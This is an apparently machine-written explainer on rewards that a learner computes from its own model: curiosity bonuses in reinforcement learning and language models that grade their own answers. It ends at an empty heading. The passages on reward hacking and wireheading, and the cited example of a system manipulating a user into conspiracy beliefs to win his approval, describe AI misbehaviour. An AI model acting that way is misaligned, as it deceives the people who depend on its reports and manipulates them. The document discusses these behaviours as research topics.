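# Rewards computed from the learner's own changing model: curiosity in reinforcement learning and language models that judge themselves

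## What it means for a learner to compute its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the program, from a source such as a game's score, a human rating, or an answer key. In some systems, it comes from the program's own model of the world or its assessment of its own work. For example, an exploring agent can earn reward for reaching places where its predictions fail, and a language model can earn reward for answers that it grades highly itself. The value of a self-computed reward depends on the learner's current parameters. Such a reward requires few or no human labels, but it changes as the learner changes, and the learner has some influence over how it changes.

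### Reinforcement learning, and how a language model fits it

At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It chooses actions using a policy, here a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run. One common method, the policy gradient, runs the policy, records the return that followed each action, and adjusts θ to make the better actions more probable. Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, which is roughly the policy's average return from that state. The difference is called the action's advantage, and training makes the action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

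Language models fit this scheme easily, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Appending the token gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The model normally receives one reward, when the answer is complete. The reward may come from a separate reward model trained on human comparisons, a rule such as a match with a known answer, or a language model acting as judge.

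One of the two algorithms that dominate current practice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question x the current policy writes a group of answers y₁, …, y_G (64 of them in the original work). Each answer gets a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is its standing within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

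Every token of an answer shares that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of answers that score above the group average and lowers the probability of the rest, while a clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing a token's probability. If all the answers earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because it computes the advantage entirely by comparing answers to the same prompt.

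GRPO usually includes a second term, the KL penalty, which discourages the current policy π_θ from drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers that the current policy writes, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the objective, and *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04.

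The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, which differs between papers. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses the starting model throughout. The iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, which slows drift within a round but sets no bound on the total. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) had no separate reference model and used the snapshot that had generated the latest samples. In those experiments, when reward came only at the end of a task, GRPO's error rose over training without the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory, so readers have to check whether each experiment uses it.

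### Two kinds of reward function

An ordinary reward is a function r(x, y) of the question x and the answer y, so the same answer to the same question gets the same reward even as the policy changes. A self-computed reward, r(x, y; θ), also depends on θ, the parameters being trained. The simplest example is in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper where an answer's reward is log π_θ(y | x), its log-probability under the current policy. Answers the model is already more likely to give therefore get higher rewards.

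The same notation works for curiosity if x is the agent's situation, y is its action, and θ covers both its policy and its world model, which predicts what the environment will do. The reward also depends on what the environment does next.

GRPO works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times, and 15 is correct. If an answer key determines the reward, each 15 gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each 12 gets about −0.77. If samples are instead rewarded for matching the most common answer, each 12 gets about +0.77 and each 15 gets about −1.29. The algorithm and the samples are the same, but the first update makes 15 more likely and the second makes 12 more likely. If a different θ had produced five 15s, the two rewards would have been the same.

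### Nonstationary, self-referential, influenceable

People who worry about self-computed rewards often run three properties together.

- A reward is **nonstationary** if the same behaviour earns different amounts at different times, as with a payment that differs on odd and even time steps.
- It is **self-referential** if its value comes from the learner's own model, as with the log-probability reward above.
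- It is **influenceable** if the learner's behaviour or updates can change how it is computed, as when a system earns a person's approval and can alter that person's tastes.

| Reward | Nonstationary | Self-referential | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | no | no | no |
| Different pay on odd and even steps | yes | no | no |
| Bonus for rarely visited states | yes | no | yes |
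| Approval of a person whose tastes the system can alter | if the tastes change | no | yes |
| Separate reward model, retrained on the policy's outputs | yes | no | yes |
| The model's own grades, within one round | no | yes | no |
| The model's own grades, across rounds | yes | yes | yes |
| Prediction error of the agent's world model | yes | yes | yes |

The odd-and-even case comes from Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*. The agent cannot affect the clock, and the clock is not part of its model. The example also shows that whether a reward is nonstationary depends on what the agent observes. If the state includes the parity of the time step, the reward becomes a fixed function.

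Their main subject is the visit-count bonus, which rewards an agent for visiting a state in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far. The agent lowers the bonus each time it visits the state, so the reward is influenceable as well as nonstationary. But N is an exact count, so it can't be wrong in the way a model can. In large environments, where exact counting is impractical, designers often estimate novelty with a neural network that trains alongside the agent. The bonus then becomes self-referential, because it changes as the network's weights change.

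A learner can influence a reward that is computed entirely outside it, most clearly when the reward comes from a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates the exposure at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he rates further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, the best policy by his ratings at each moment is to convert him and keep exposing him. If the system leaves Bob alone, his ratings never change, so a reward can be influenceable and still be stationary under a given policy. At the opposite extreme, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses "uninfluenceable" only for reward learning that background facts about the environment entirely determine.

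*DeepSeekMath* describes a more conventional example, an iterative form of GRPO that keeps training the reward model on new samples from the policy. The policy's outputs therefore affect its future scores, although a separate network computes those scores.

Self-reference without the other two properties is the unusual case, and whether a method fits it depends on the time scale. In the best-known self-judging method, a model grades a batch of its own answers, and those grades stay fixed while training produces the next model, so only self-reference holds within that round. In the next round the new model does the grading, and the other two properties return.

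It matters to separate these problems because they have different remedies. Giving an agent the time step or the visit counts as input removes the nonstationarity but doesn't correct a grader that is wrong. Freezing the grader stops the learner from altering it but also keeps its errors in place.

### Where the two families come from

Curiosity as a reward goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers of 1991. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined it as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". His earlier scheme rewarded the agent whenever its world model's predictions failed to match reality. As the model learned a region, the reward there shrank, and the agent became what Schmidhuber called "bored" and moved on to parts it could not yet predict. But where the environment is partly random, the model never stops making errors, so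 the agent keeps collecting reward for watching noise. Schmidhuber therefore proposed rewarding the model's expected improvement instead of its error. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive both versions as special cases of a single newer reward. The term curiosity reward covers both here.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, gave self-judging of language models its name. Developers usually fit a reward model to human preferences and then freeze it, and Yuan and colleagues argued that the quality of this frozen model limits what the language model can learn. They had one model both answer prompts and grade the answers. It wrote four candidate answers to each prompt and graded each from 0 to 5. The best and worst formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate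 reward model. The resulting model wrote and graded the next batch. The process still relied on people, because the first model had trained on 3,200 human-written examples and on grading examples that agreed with human rankings.

Self-judging rewards now come in three kinds. A verdict reward comes from the model's own grading or comparison of its answers, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. A confidence reward is higher when the model's output probabilities are more concentrated. A voting reward goes to answers that match the most common one among the model's own samples, as in the arithmetic case above. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, catalogue many formulas for confidence and voting rewards but exclude general verdict methods as a different subject.

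Researchers treat the two families as related. Yang and colleagues list adaptations of curiosity methods to language models under "intrinsic motivation", and the same table includes a method whose only reward is the model's certainty. The families are similar in structure, but their rewards are nearly opposite in sign. Prediction-error curiosity gives a high reward where the model predicts poorly, while a confidence reward is high where the model is certain.

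### Four disagreements

The deepest dispute is over whether a learner that computes its own reward gains new information. A curious agent must act to earn its reward, and each action brings an observation from outside the agent, whereas a language model that grades its own answers may see only its own text. He and colleagues conclude that confidence and voting rewards amplify preferences the model already has, an effect known as sharpening. But Yuan and colleagues report that their model became a better grader as well as a better writer, which is hard to explain if self-grading only reinforces what the model already does. Interacting with an environment does not guarantee that a curious agent learns about it, either. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a machine on which an agent can either find out whether an alarm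 will ever ring or play with a display of random digits that follow a known rule. Several standard exploration rewards are highest for agents that choose the display.

Researchers also disagree about how a changing reward affects training. The usual convergence results assume a fixed reward, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat a changing one as a defect to engineer away. Schmidhuber relied on the change, because a reward that never faded would leave the agent where it started. Yuan and colleagues also wanted a grader that changes during training. In tests of confidence and voting rewards by He and colleagues, performance rose early and later fell under every method.

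A learner can raise its reward without doing any better, which is called reward hacking. In the extreme form, wireheading, the learner controls the measurement itself, for instance by choosing its own grade. A model can grow more certain without growing more accurate, and *CREAM* (2024), which proposes a way to steady self-rewarding training, notes that nothing guarantees that a model ranks its own answers accurately. How often reward hacking happens and what determines whether it does are open questions. He et al. attribute the outcome mostly to the starting model, arguing that the reward helps if the model's confidence tracks correctness and that training fails badly otherwise.

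The last disagreement is about outside checks, meaning signals that do not depend on the learner's parameters, such as a known answer, a program's execution or a fixed judge. A KL penalty does not qualify, because it limits how far the policy moves without testing whether the movement was right. *CREAM* compares the model's rankings across successive rounds, but it is doubtful that an earlier version of the learner counts as an outside check. He et al. have preliminary evidence that rewards that exploit the gap between finding an answer and checking it continue to produce improvement where purely internal rewards collapse. Researchers have not settled how much outside signal a training run needs, or whether self-judging still adds anything once there is enough.

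## The case for curiosity rewards

An agent's actions determine much of what it observes. Advocates of curiosity rewards argue that the agent should choose actions that yield data for improving its world model, because a better model will help with whatever task comes later. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, puts the argument in terms of compression. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps searching for shorter ways to encode the record. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. One of his examples is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that saves many bits in describing falling apples.

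Under this rule, an agent earns reward only from regularities that it has not yet learned but can learn. It gains nothing from white noise, which it cannot learn to predict, or from a dark room, where it can already predict everything. Schmidhuber concedes that a sufficiently general learner would discover the value of exploring without this bonus, but he would still build it in because real agents have limited computing power and external rewards may be very rare. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with future tasks, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

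Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, adds that external rewards can be misleading as well as absent. A baby might want a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the reward is for getting closer to the box, the baby will crawl to the foot of the cupboard and reach up in vain. A baby who forgets the sweets and plays will eventually learn to walk, push chairs and climb, and can then reach the box easily.

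Oudeyer describes a robot experiment with the same structure. The engineers wanted the robot to move a ball that was out of its reach. To do so, it had to use a joystick to steer a toy crane into the ball, and random arm movements almost never produced that whole sequence. They let the robot set its own goals and focus on those where it was making the most progress. It started with moving its hand, which led it to knock the joystick. By practising with the joystick, it discovered how to move the crane, and then the ball, all within a few hours. The robot could not control some things around it, such as a second robot, but it made no progress with these and so had no reason to keep trying.

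### Four formulas

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Its world model, with parameters θ, had given that outcome the probability p_θ(s′ | s, a). The simplest curiosity reward is the model's **prediction error**:

r = −log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

This quantity, the surprisal, is large when the model assigned the outcome a low probability. If the model predicts a single outcome ŝ′ rather than probabilities, the squared distance ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² measures surprise instead.

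**Learning progress** compares the model before and after it trains on the new observation. With θ⁺ for the updated parameters, the reward is

r = log p_θ⁺(s′ | s, a) − log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

**Bayesian information gain** measures how far the observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let ω stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and h for everything the agent has seen and done so far. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs about ω after and before the observation:

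r = KL( p(ω | h, s′) ‖ p(ω | h) )

Its average over the possible outcomes is the mutual information I(s′; ω | h), or how much the agent can expect to learn about ω from the next observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats this quantity as the ideal that other curiosity rewards approximate. Computing it is rarely practical, because the agent would need an explicit set of possible environments and would need to update its beliefs over all of them.

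**Random network distillation**, or RND, comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It uses a network f whose weights are random and never change, and a second network f̂_θ that trains to copy f's output on the observations the agent has met. The reward is the copying error:

r = ‖f̂_θ(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The outputs of f are arbitrary, but the second network's error in copying them measures novelty, because a neural network usually copies well on inputs like those it has trained on and badly on others. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits and found that the second network's error on new images of a digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

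### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Most of the well-known experiments used prediction error, which an agent can compute from the model it is already training. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wrote that nobody yet had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the model had to predict.

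Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts every pixel will always be wrong about the leaves, so the agent will always be rewarded for watching them. They wanted the model to represent things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as another driver's vehicle, and to leave out everything else, including the leaves.

They did this with an **inverse-dynamics model**. An encoder φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features. The inverse model receives the features of two successive images, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training therefore pushes φ to keep whatever helps identify the action. The movement of leaves does not help, so training does not push φ to encode it. A separate forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action, and the squared error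 of this prediction is the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested a curious agent in a nine-room maze built in VizDoom, a research version of the game *Doom*, where the only external reward was one point for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, the agent learned to find the vest every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of its runs, though each method was run only three times. When the 270-step test was repeated with white noise filling 40% of the agent's view, the curious agent still found the vest every time. A version that predicted raw pixels had managed that maze without the noise but did much worse with it.

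The method does not fully produce the features its designers wanted. Another driver's car matters to the agent, but the car's movements may not help the encoder guess which action the agent just took, so the encoder may discard them along with the leaves.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents could learn with prediction error as their only reward. They used 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes, and recorded game scores only to evaluate the agents. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal information about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent given one point for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, dying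 returned the agent to the start, which its model already predicted well, so the agents learned to avoid dying.

The study compared four kinds of input for the forward model: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), and features from a fixed random network. Pixels did badly everywhere. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In a larger training run, an agent that collected experience from 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* at once discovered 11 levels of the game. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

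Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than that. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers arrange them so that players who make progress keep meeting new things. In *Breakout*, for example, each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. That explanation fits the results, but it also makes games a favourable test, so the results are weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to be explored.

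One of the mazes gave a more direct measure of usefulness. It had nine rooms, with a single external reward in the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find it in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

### The noisy television

The trap that Schmidhuber identified in 1991 is usually illustrated with a television showing static, which an agent rewarded for prediction error would never stop watching. Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they tested for it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

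Inverse-dynamics features coped with Pathak and colleagues' white noise because the noise did not depend on the agent's actions. A channel change, however, shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to register what is on the screen to identify that action. The forward model then has to predict a random channel. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, describe the agent as holding the television's remote control. It can produce surprises at any time without learning anything from them.

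A television is an artificial case, but the same problem occurred in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an ordinary game with very rare rewards. The RND experiments included a comparison agent whose reward was its error in predicting the next observation, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary could not tell whether its next step would take it across. Because the agent could never learn to predict this, it kept receiving the reward.

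RND avoids this because the agent does not have to forecast anything. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, and the second network can match it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward and 400 for the comparison agent. It was the first method to beat the human average there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Across six hard games, however, RND clearly beat the agent without curiosity in only three, and neither agent scored in *Pitfall!*.

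A novelty reward can also encourage behaviour that isn't useful. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous moments stay novel because they are rare in the agent's experience. The agent also seldom completed the first level, which requires saving keys for two final doors instead of spending them on easier ones, because the novelty reward for saving them was too small. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the method also depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network, and that the reward disappears as the copying network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target outputs from a normal distribution to make the reward more consistent.

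### Surprise as information plus noise

Elmoznino and colleagues prove an identity that explains the television. For an ideal predictor, one that weighs every possible environment correctly in light of the evidence,

expected surprisal = I(s′; ω | h) + H(s′ | h, ω)

The first term is the expected information gain. The second is entropy, the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. Learning reduces the first term to zero but doesn't change the second.

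Two coins illustrate the difference. The first is fair, and the agent knows it, so every toss carries one bit of surprisal, all of it noise. The second has the same face on both sides, but the agent does not know which face. Its first toss also carries one bit of surprisal, all of it information, and later tosses carry none. Prediction error rewards the first toss of either coin equally, but after that it rewards only tosses of the fair coin, from which the agent can learn nothing.

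A real neural network is an imperfect predictor, which adds further error. It may be too small for the problem, or its training may not have found the best available solution. Either fault can also keep the reward high where the agent has stopped learning.

An example with two rooms illustrates the consequences for behaviour. A display in room A always shows 1, while a display in room B shows 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The model starts with a prediction for each room and, after each visit, moves that room's prediction halfway toward the number displayed. If its first prediction in room A is 0, its errors over the first four visits are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In room B, its average error is 0.5 for any prediction between 0 and 1.

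| Visit | Error in A | Average error in B | Progress in A | Progress in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error starts in room A. Both rooms give the same reward on the second visit, and room B gives more from the third visit on, so the agent moves there and stays, and its total reward grows without limit. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on in room A, and nothing in room B. Its total reward in room A cannot exceed 1, the prediction error it started with there.

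### Whether learning progress solves the problem

In theory, Schmidhuber's 1991 revision had already solved the television problem, but progress is hard to measure. One reason is the computation required. The agent has to update its model and evaluate it again for each observation it scores, which Elmoznino and colleagues call impractical at scale.

A less obvious obstacle is that the agent sees only one outcome at a time, never an average error. Suppose the guess in room B is 0.5 and the display shows 1. The model moves its guess to 0.75, and its error on that outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.25, an apparent gain of 0.25. If the display shows 0 next time, the error falls from 0.75 to 0.375, another apparent gain. The model is only moving its guess toward the latest number, but its measured progress averages 0.25 per visit forever. In room A, measured progress drops below that on the third visit,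 so an agent that measures progress this way leaves for room B at the same point as the prediction-error agent.

The false progress shrinks if the model gives each new outcome less weight as its experience grows. But neural networks in reinforcement learning are usually trained at a rate that stays high enough for recent data to change them, so the problem can persist.

Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, avoided scoring the model on the outcome it had just trained on. Their reward asks whether an observation helps to predict a later one:

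r = (error in predicting a later observation without the current one) − (error in predicting it with the current one)

Static on a screen does not help to predict later static, so the two errors are about equal and the reward is near zero. One test used a small world with a fixed object in one room and an object that jumped around at random in another. In 400-step episodes, the prediction-error agent observed the random object for 158 steps on average and almost never saw the fixed one. An agent rewarded for ordinary learning progress observed the fixed object for 27 steps and the random one for 23, much like an agent acting at random. Azar and colleagues' agent, predicting four steps ahead, observed the fixed object for 300 steps and the random one for 1.4.

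It did less well when the random object drifted one square at a time. Seeing where such an object is now helps predict where it will be next, even though the agent learns nothing new about how the world works. Agents that looked one or two steps ahead spent about 350 steps watching the drifting object. The agent that looked four steps ahead ignored it, because a sighting was less useful for predicting the object's position four steps later. But in a larger maze, only the agents looking one or two steps ahead reached the last room, while those looking five or ten steps ahead did not.

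Elmoznino and colleagues' theory explains the drifting object and shows how general the difficulty is. They studied rewards computed from an **in-context learner**, a sequence model that predicts better as it reads more of an episode, without changing its weights. They trained the model in advance and froze it while the policy learned. This saves the computation needed for repeated updates, because the model can predict with or without an observation depending on whether it is included in the input or masked.

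Their negative result is that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities equals the expected information gain in every environment where outcomes are partly random and depend on the previous state. The proof constructs two environments that give the same expected reward but differ in how much the agent can learn. In this setting, even ordinary learning progress can't be computed from the model's predictions. It depends on the probability the model would assign to the last transition after being updated on that transition, and by then the agent has left the state where the transition began.

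Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward that adds up how much an observation improves the prediction of everything that follows in the episode. In expectation, this reward equals the information gain, plus a term for the direct influence of one state on the next, minus a term that fades as the episode grows longer. The influence term made the drifting object attractive. Removing it entirely would require predicting only observations infinitely far in the future, which no practical model can do. The theorem rules out a version that is exactly right in every environment, but it does not show that such rewards work badly, since the influence term may be small in many environments.

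The positive result covers **experimental design**, where each outcome depends on the action and the hidden facts but not on the previous state, as when a chemist starts every trial with fresh materials. The influence term then vanishes, and the new reward approaches the true information gain as episodes lengthen. Learning progress can also be computed, using the probability the model would assign to the same result if the action were repeated. Learning progress overstates the information gain, for the same reason that room B seemed to offer progress, but for an ideal predictor the overstatement shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates.

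Elmoznino and colleagues tested both rewards in three tasks of this kind: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, and a symbolic game of working out which potions transform which stones. In the noise-free versions of the two games, surprisal worked about as well as the alternatives. They then added noise, for example by secretly replacing one colour of peg in every *Mastermind* guess with a random one. Agents trained on surprisal did worse than agents acting at random, while the other two rewards still worked. In the function task, surprisal rose during training while the resulting predictions got worse.

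All three tasks are small, and the theory assumes a model that predicts ideally. Elmoznino and colleagues expect a model trained on random behaviour to become less accurate when a curious policy produces unusual data. Retraining the model alongside the policy would address that, but the reward would then change during training, which could cause instability.

### Estimating the noise directly

Another approach keeps prediction error but subtracts the part that learning cannot remove. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had their network predict both the mean and variance of each outcome, then subtracted the predicted variance from the squared error. In small grid-based mazes with a switchable television, an agent with this reward still explored widely, while one rewarded for plain prediction error got stuck.

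Bhaskara and Wang's *Curiosity-Critic*, from April 2026, reaches a similar reward from a different starting point. They begin with the improvement that each training update brings on every transition the agent has ever visited. Recomputing all those errors at every step would be far too slow. But when they add up the improvements over a whole training run, the intermediate errors cancel, and each visit contributes only its error at the time minus the error that remains once training is over. A second network, the critic φ, estimates that final error, which gives the reward

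r = (current prediction error) − φ(s, a)

In the two-room example, a perfect critic would give 0.5 for room B and 0 for room A, so the average reward in room B would be zero. But Bhaskara and Wang train the critic on the error that remains after each update, the same noisy measurement that ordinary learning progress uses. The critic averages this error over many visits and similar places, which removes the scatter but not the bias. In room B, each update halves the error on that visit's number, so the remaining error averages 0.25. The critic would learn to predict 0.25, and the learner would keep receiving a reward of about 0.25 per visit. Smaller updates would bring the critic's prediction closer to 0.5.

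They tested the idea on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured the world model's average error on the learnable half, over five runs:

| Reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
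| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

One-step learning progress did worse than random movement in four of the five runs. RND did well when given the agent's position but failed when given the pixels, because every random pattern was new to the copying network. RND's protection against unpredictable transitions does not extend to observations that are endlessly new.

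Random movement works unusually well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang expect it to do far worse in a maze. By step 400, their critic's estimate of the noise in the random cells was within 5% of the true level. They have not yet tested the critic outside this grid, so it is unclear whether it can estimate noise from realistic images.

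The critic can also misjudge how noisy a cell is, and only some of these errors lead to their own correction. If it underestimates the noise in a random cell, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data to correct the estimate. If it overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the reward falls to zero and the agent has no incentive to return and collect that data. In the grid experiment, the agent moved at random 30% of the time, which would have brought it back to some of those cells anyway.

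## The case for letting a language model judge itself

Unlike a curious agent, a language model that grades its own answers collects no new observations, so any improvement has to come from something already in the model. Advocates of self-judging argue that a model can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. They add that training may improve the model's judging as well as its writing, which would raise the limit on how much it can improve. They also have practical reasons, since human feedback is expensive, answer keys exist only for some subjects, and people may be unable to grade the work of models more capable than themselves.

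### Checking can be easier than writing

Someone who can't solve an equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry in language models and offers a reason from computational complexity. Finding a model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

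*Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this asymmetry the **generation–verification gap**. Researchers measure it by having a model score its own answers, giving more weight to the high-scoring ones, and checking how much the average quality rises.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, picks the right one 80% of the time. If it writes two answers, both are right 16% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Keeping the answer it picks gives a right answer in 16% + 0.8 × 48%, or about 54%, of cases. Training the model to write the answers it picks moves its accuracy from 40% toward 54%, without an answer key. A judge that picks correctly half the time doesn't improve accuracy, and a worse one lowers it. The model's answers must also vary, because choosing between identical answers makes no difference.

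A policy trained with a fixed judge stops improving once the judge can no longer distinguish the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model that judges itself can avoid this limit. Grading can be described in a prompt like any other task, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading.

### Three rounds of self-grading

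Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had also ranked several answers to each prompt. Rankings alone don't show a model how to grade, so the researchers had an early version of the model write justifications and scores, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. That gave them 1,630 grading examples.

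Following the grading prompt, the model awarded up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The prompt's wording greatly affected how often the model agreed with human rankings. Before training on the grading examples, it agreed on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with another prompt, under which it chose one of five described levels of quality.

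A separate, fixed model supplied new prompts. The model in training graded each of its four answers three times, and the verdict reward is the average grade:

r(x, y; θ) = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

Each grade g is sampled from the model's own output, given the grading prompt, the question x and the answer y. The reward is the average grade, so grades of 4, 5 and 4 give a reward of 4.33.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model on the best and worst answers to each prompt, unless their rewards were equal. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one and π_ref for the model at the start of the round. DPO minimises

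L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of the round, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to that change. The size of the difference in grades does not enter the formula, so a pair graded 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair graded 4.33 and 4.

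The contrast between preferred and rejected answers appears to be essential. The model did not improve when the researchers instead added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the ordinary training data. The method may therefore work less well if preferred and rejected answers become too similar in later rounds.

The table gives the results after each round. The win rate is the share of the 805 test prompts in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people.

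| Round | Win rate | Agreement with people | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Round 1 only trained the model on human seed data, so only the two later rounds involved self-judging. Those two rounds doubled the win rate, but answers also became more than twice as long, and language model judges tend to score long answers higher. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

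The improvement in judging is the more interesting result because the new training data contained no grading examples, but it is small. The human-derived grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-judging added three points, and the test set was small enough that chance could account for some of them. The loop worked much less well without the human-derived examples. The model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first self-judged round, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment.

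The gains varied by subject, with little or none in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when each round of training should stop.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

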